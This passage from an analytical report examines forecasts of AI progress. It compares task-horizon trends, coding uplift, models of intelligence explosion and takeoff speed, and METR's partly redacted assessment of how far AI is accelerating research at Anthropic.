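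A rough calculation gives a shift close to the year and a half by which Kokotajlo's median moved. It starts from a task horizon of 1 hour and 10 minutes and makes each doubling 8% shorter than the last. If the first doubling takes 5.5 months and the threshold is three years, the horizon reaches it in 44 months. If the first doubling takes four months and the threshold is one year, the horizon reaches it in 30 months, which is 14 months sooner. Only part of the change came from measurements, since the lower threshold was a judgement about one model.

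By August 2026 the group no longer considered task horizons the best basis for its forecast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that it is unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The second is that disagreement about superexponential growth leads to vastly different predictions.

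The method they now prefer extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the same growth would take 18 months. The shape matters much less in this method because the target is far fewer doublings away.

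But uplift is harder to measure than a horizon. Surveys of Anthropic's employees put it at 4 in April 2026, while METR's study of developers put it between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR said was probably too low. The new method reduces the dispute about shape but makes the forecast depend on a starting value for uplift, and estimates of that value differ widely.

### Arrival date and takeoff speed

Forecasters estimate separately when AI will reach a milestone (the arrival date) and how quickly it will get from there to a much higher one (takeoff speed). In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, with about one more year to superintelligence. Lifland's was the early 2030s, with about two more years to superintelligence. In August, their group began to model the time needed to retrain an AI before it benefits from better software, which slowed the forecast takeoff.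 Halstead separately set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for delays that the model leaves out.

A long wait can therefore end in a fast takeoff. Horizons might double at a constant rate until AI could do nearly all research tasks, and research could then accelerate. Horizons could also grow superexponentially without much effect on research output if something other than task length held research back.

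In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. Either outcome is possible in the model. Tadepalli distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

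Neither is enough alone. If AI gets more efficient but still can't do some essential tasks, people doing those tasks limit the pace of research. If AI can do more tasks but is no more efficient, the company has to spread the same compute over more work. Progress accelerates only if two ratios are both greater than 1:

efficiency: r_E = g_ν / g_R

capability: r_C = k · s · g_h / ((1 − σ) · g_R)

Here g_ν, g_R and g_h are the growth rates of AI efficiency, research effort and the time horizon. k is how quickly the amount of research work declines as task length increases, and s is the share of horizon growth that comes from better software rather than more compute. σ is how easily progress on one research task can substitute for progress on another. The efficiency condition is a version of the comparison between λ and β in Ord's equation, which determines whether improvements outpace the growing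 difficulty of finding new ideas.

The parameter k determines how much of the work that only people can do is automated each time the horizon doubles. Tadepalli estimated k at 1.31 from the human completion times of 96 METR tasks. At that value, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work, so two doublings would leave 16% of the original work to people and three would leave less than 7%.

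| Quantity | Central value |
|---|---|
| Efficiency growth, g_ν | 0.92 a year |
| Growth in research effort, g_R | 0.86 a year |
| Horizon growth, g_h (131-day doubling time) | 1.93 a year |
| Software's share of horizon growth, s | 0.46 |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 |
| Efficiency ratio, r_E | 1.07 |
| Capability ratio, r_C | 3.45 |

The growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 0.86 means research effort grows about 2.4-fold each year. At these values both conditions hold, but the efficiency condition only barely does. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 draws. In another 37%, only the capability condition held, meaning that AI takes over research tasks quickly but research doesn't keep accelerating. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges only reflect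 how much published estimates vary.

In this model, a faster horizon trend has almost no effect on the result. Replacing the 131-day doubling time with METR's newer 3.6 months raises the capability ratio from 3.45 to about 4.1 and leaves the efficiency ratio at 1.07. The capability ratio would stay above 1 even with a doubling time of 15 months. Knowing the exact growth rate of horizons would remove almost none of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45%. The calculation uses a constant doubling time for past horizons, so both conditions for an explosion can hold while horizons are still growing exponentially. If an explosion then began, horizons would also grow superexponentially, because the model ties them to the overall level of AI technology.

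These results depend on strong simplifications. The model assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, whereas agents at OpenAI passed most checks on training runs but failed most complex programming tasks on inference. It also takes the spread of task lengths from METR's suite, which may not match real research. Plausible values of k run from 0.52 to 1.87, and at the lowest value each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work. The model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of compute for experiments can't slow progress in the model. Its main contribution is to show that a fast takeoff needs at least two things, and that time horizons measure only one of them.

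### How past forecasts compare with the results

After 2025 ended, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions that they and their coauthors had made for that year in *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a score of 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario. METR's 80% horizon scored 1.04 against a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates, but 0.66 against the curve on the scenario's published graph. That graph contained an error and showed faster growth than the model predicted.

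Readers who compared new AI models with the graph, as some did when METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, were therefore testing a curve that the forecasting model hadn't produced. The forecasting model's actual prediction did well in its first nine months, but this is little evidence for or against superexponential growth, because exponential and superexponential growth barely differ over that period. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, two doublings take 9 months when the doubling time is constant and 8.6 months when the second doubling is 10% shorter.

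Across all the scenario's numerical predictions, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the takeoff it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, while the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5% against a predicted 85%. The speed-up of AI research was far behind the prediction. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts argued that it had reached only 17% of the predicted value, and that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute most of this shortfall to having overestimated the speed-up that already existed in early 2025. The objection still matters because the feedback that drives the scenario's takeoff depends more on research speed than on test scores. With more data, the group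 raised its estimate of the overall pace to about 75% in July and to a range of 70 to 90% in August.

Ryan Greenblatt estimated in August 2025 that the horizons METR measures were doubling every 135 days that year. Extending that rate from GPT-5's 2.3 hours gives about 26 hours for November 2026, close to the 27 that METR measured. But the new suite is harder, and if 27 hours on it corresponds to about 54 on the old scale, growth was faster than this extension implied.

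Cotra forecast a similar number, 24 hours, in January 2026. The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra raised the estimate because growth might have sped up. The March forecast of more than 100 hours relied on an uncertain measurement of Opus 4.6 and on agents that had built a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The January forecast was much closer to the measured 27 hours, but on the old scale each forecast was off by roughly a factor of two.

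Horizons may be far longer on tasks that are easier to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026, AIs would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check and need few new ideas. METR's 27-hour figure doesn't test this forecast, because its suite covers a wider mix of work. Two forecasters who agree about AI capabilities can therefore give horizons that differ by a factor of hundreds if they have different tasks in mind. The Redwood piece also raised its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

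The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both earlier and later. The table shows Lifland's medians, or the group's shared view where noted. The milestones differ slightly, and the most demanding is the superhuman AI researcher in the last row.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Early 2032 |
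| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 (whole group) |

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published their largest revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10, ten days before METR's new horizon measurements. They relied mainly on a METR estimate that wasn't based on horizons, which was that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI, which would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, so either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high.

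All of them now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up gives February 2027. The straight-line method assumes no further acceleration, so the forecast of 2027 doesn't depend on a superexponential curve. The threshold is now close enough that the shape of the curve matters little, as with a one-month horizon.

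What happens after that milestone is much less certain. The group gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's report concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often accept that AI research will be automated, but think the need to collect data will then delay progress in other fields. Evidence that AI research has sped up gives them no reason to change their minds about that delay, so it supports the group's date for an AI researcher better than its forecast of a fast takeoff.

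## Whether the speed-up comes from AI improving AI

AI research automation is very unlikely to have caused the 2024 speed-up. Reinforcement learning is a better explanation because it fits both the timing and the kinds of task that improved most. AI seems to have sped up work at Anthropic since late 2025, but the published evidence doesn't show that this effect is compounding.

### What each cause predicts

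A shorter doubling time suggests a fast takeoff only if its cause can shorten it again. The three main explanations differ on whether that can happen, so they imply different doubling times over the next year or two.

| Cause | Doubling time in the next readings | Where else it would show |
|---|---|---|
| One-off gain from reinforcement learning | Steady, or longer once the gain runs out | Mostly on tasks that a program can score |
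| Rising spending | Rises and falls with the growth of budgets | In compute, before it shows in horizons |
| Feedback from AI research automation | Keeps falling, at least for some time | In progress that outpaces compute, first in unreleased models |

Evidence that AI helps researchers is not enough to establish the third pattern. If AI made a company's progress 1.7 times as fast and the factor stayed at 1.7, a doubling time of six months would drop to about three and a half months and stay there, as in an ordinary trend break. The doubling time would keep falling only if each better model raised the factor again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

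### Reinforcement learning and the speed-up of 2024

Task horizons began doubling faster during 2024, but even a year later it was doubtful whether AI tools helped programmers. METR (2026) ran an experiment in early 2025 in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Staff at AI companies may have benefited more from the tools, but probably not enough to have doubled the pace of progress in 2024.

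Epoch AI found the speed-up mainly in reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, while other models improved at close to the old rate. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4o scored 128.8 in May 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best non-reasoning model when it came out in early February 2025, scored 135.8. That is a gain of about 9.5 points a year. The best models of any kind gained about 8 points a year before the speed-up and about 15 afterwards.

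Companies could scale up reinforcement learning very quickly because they had used so little compute for it. Suppose it starts with 1% of training compute and grows tenfold a year, while total training compute grows 3.3-fold. Its share is 3% after one year, 9% after two, 28% after three and 84% after four. From then on, it can grow only about as fast as total training compute.

The LessWrong post that predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027 relied on this reasoning. Its author thought reinforcement learning probably had little more than a year of rapid scaling left, and expected doubling times to return to seven months in 2027. The two fast years would still have made models' horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied. Companies would have gained about two years of ordinary progress without increasing their compute any faster than before. The author also acknowledged that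 growth might speed up instead if models became useful enough to accelerate research.

METR's November 2026 reading, in which Kinniment and colleagues still report a doubling time of 3.6 months, is only weak evidence against the forecast, because a trend fitted from 2024 onward hardly changes if growth slows in its last year. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months through 2024 and 2025, and the doubling time then rose steadily to seven months by the end of 2026, a line fitted to models released at even intervals up to November would give a doubling time of about 3.7 months.

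The horizons themselves are a better test. The longest rose from 5.3 hours in November 2025 to 27 hours a year later, a doubling every 5.1 months if both task suites used the same scale. The true doubling time is probably shorter, because the new suite is harder. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the longest horizon would have reached only about 17 hours. Horizons therefore did not return to that pace in 2026, though the change of suite could hide a partial slowdown.

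### Spending and the cost of long tasks

Rising spending doesn't explain the 2024 speed-up well, because OpenAI's compute grew at a roughly constant rate throughout that period. It could matter more from 2026 onward, because faster revenue growth gives AI companies more money for compute. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026.

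Todd attributes this apparently superexponential growth to Anthropic's rising share of the combined revenue, since Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. For example, suppose one company earns nine times as much as another and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the smaller one grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although each company's growth rate stays constant. The combined rate can never exceed tenfold. If task horizons followed budgets that grew this way, their doubling time would shorten for a few years and then level off.

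The doubling time would lengthen again if spending growth slowed. In *Long Tasks, Expert Developers, and the Work Between Benchmarks*, Becker, who works at METR, considers how much a slowdown in compute growth around 2028 would delay month-long horizons. He notes that the relevant compute could be the total research budget, the part used for experiments or the part used for training. A company could protect one of these while cutting another, so total spending is only a rough guide.

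Longer horizons might also depend on spending more to run each task. Ord has argued that using more computing power per answer drove much of the recent growth. If so, this is another gain companies can't repeat indefinitely. Cost was not yet a limit in 2025, when METR's longer runs cost at most a tenth as much as hiring a skilled person, as David Rein told AXRP.

A person's wages also rise with the length of a task, so the agent's cost should be measured per hour of human work replaced. If that cost stays constant, long tasks never become uneconomic. If it doubles whenever the horizon doubles, an agent that starts at a tenth of the human cost will match it after 3.3 doublings, or about a year at 3.6 months per doubling. Horizons could keep growing after that, but companies would have little reason to use agents for the longest tasks agents can do unless people were scarce or too slow.

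### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own improvement comes from inside one company, Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises an investigation that METR published on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's list, which Mowshowitz quotes, also includes scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

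METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, with factors of 1.3 and 3 also plausible. The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

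The factor falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR says the difference may arise because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which counts against the spending explanation at Anthropic. But it thought other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

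Readers can't check how METR reached the 80%. According to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These would have been the most useful data for judging whether the feedback can compound, but they might not have settled the question. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

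The time horizons do not clearly show an acceleration this large. If each point on the index corresponds to the same number of horizon doublings throughout, a twofold acceleration would cut a doubling time of 110 days to 55, and the best horizon would have grown from 5.3 hours in November 2025 to more than 500 hours a year later. Even the factor of 1.4 for all developers implies about 130 hours. METR measured 27 hours for public models. For the figures to match, an hour on the new suite would have to equal about five hours on the old one with the factor of 1.4, or about 20 with the factor of two. Unreleased models may account for part of the gap, since METR's assessment included them and the 27-hour figure does not.

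### Why faster researchers don't halve the doubling time

Estimates of how much AI helps researchers are often higher than estimates of how much faster AI is improving. Progress also depends on compute, which AI tools don't directly supply. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make compute about 3.5 times as effective each year, and OpenAI's compute has itself grown roughly 3.3-fold a year. The natural logarithms of these factors are 1.25 and 1.19, so each contributes about half of the growth. If software progress becomes m times as fast while compute grows at its usual rate, a doubling time of 3.6 months becomes

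d = 3.6 × (1.19 + 1.25) / (1.19 + 1.25m)

Doubling the speed of software progress (m = 2) therefore shortens the doubling time only to 2.4 months.

Software progress also needs compute for experiments. The table compares two simple assumptions about how much this limits researchers. In the first, m is the square root of researchers' output, so a fourfold increase in output doubles the speed of software progress. In the second, researchers originally spend half their time waiting for experiments, and AI shortens only the other half.

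| Researchers' output | Doubling time, square-root rule | Doubling time, half the time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 2 times | 3.0 months | 3.1 months |
| 4 times | 2.4 months | 2.8 months |
| 8 times | 1.9 months | 2.6 months |
| Unlimited | No lower limit | 2.4 months |

Halving the doubling time requires almost nine times the output under the first assumption and is impossible under the second. More efficient experiments would loosen the limit, and AI may help design them.

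The same calculation makes METR's estimate for Anthropic surprising. If AI alone made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, with compute growing at its usual rate, the square-root rule implies that researchers' output rose more than fivefold. Most direct estimates are much lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, puts the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4-fold at the start of the year and 1.6-fold by the time of writing. AI's help may have grown very quickly after that, compute may matter less than this calculation assumes, or METR may have overestimated AI's share.

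### Whether feedback is already visible

Code output offers some support for a large effect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were merging eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before 2025, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". According to Kwa (2026), if each new line is as good and as concise as the older code, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. AI-written code may well be wordier, and engineers can now write software that would not have been worth the effort before.

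Anthropic's own statements have also moved towards a large effect. In August 2026, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and that it was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests were saturating (Benzinga, 2026). A private version was more equivocal, putting the central estimate just below two and calling it plausible that the true factor was higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

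If METR is roughly right, these effects arrived sooner, and at much shorter task horizons, than some forecasters expected. The LessWrong forecast that predicted a slowdown included a guess that AI would need horizons of about six months to double the speed of research inside AI companies, with such horizons not expected before 2028. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

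Older causes may be enough to explain the speed-up. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier AECI trend of 13.6 points a year, a lead of about five months. But it reportedly belonged to a new, larger class of model, and a single jump from a larger model would be another one-off gain. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released soon afterwards, was only one point above the trend. If automated research had sped up all of Anthropic's work, Opus 4.7 should have been well above the trend too.

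Productivity studies are also consistent with a small effect. When METR repeated its developer experiment with tools from late 2025, returning participants finished tasks 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because the estimates are subject to selection effects in who took part and which tasks they submitted.

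Survey estimates are larger. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable as it would have been without AI in March 2025, and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. They expected this multiplier to reach 2.5 by March 2027. It would therefore rise by about 50% in the first year and 25% in the second, so participants did not expect the effect to accelerate.

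Survey answers depend heavily on the question. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in April. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this would literally mean that AI helped Anthropic as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The author thought this very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) judged the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report to be weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. But the same review criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it.

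AI probably accounts for some of Anthropic's recent acceleration, since training compute did not grow faster and the gains from reinforcement learning had already raised the earlier rate that METR used for comparison. The evidence that AI's effect on research speed compounds is much weaker. It covers about one year at one company, and a one-time increase in research speed would explain it as well as a continuing increase would.

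### How release dates hide recent acceleration

Companies use their best models before the public can. Anthropic's chart of code per engineer marks internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's release. If every model comes out L months after its developer starts using it, then

H_public(t) = H_internal(t − L)

A constant delay moves the curve to the right without changing its shape, so under steady exponential growth the public and internal doubling times are the same. When doubling times are shortening, the public doubling time is always longer than the current internal one.

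Fitting a trend adds to the delay, because a doubling time estimated from the past year of releases roughly matches the middle of that year. With a release lag of four months, the estimate reflects the doubling time inside the company about ten months earlier. Suppose the internal doubling time starts at 3.6 months and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. After two years, the internal doubling time is down to 1.2 months, but the public trend still gives about 2.2 months.

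Anthropic's data show a small effect of this kind. Mowshowitz argues that with public models alone, one could still describe the record as a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged growth. Adding the unreleased models makes that description harder to defend and raises the estimated growth rate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate. The unreleased models cover only the latest few months, and part of the increase could be noise.

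A growing lag can also produce a false slowdown. If longer safety tests raise the delay from two months to six over the course of a year, that year's releases reflect only eight months of internal progress. An internal doubling time of 3.6 months would then appear as 5.4 months in public, much like the slowdown expected when reinforcement learning can't be scaled much further. A shrinking delay would make public progress look faster, which would resemble feedback from AI improving AI.
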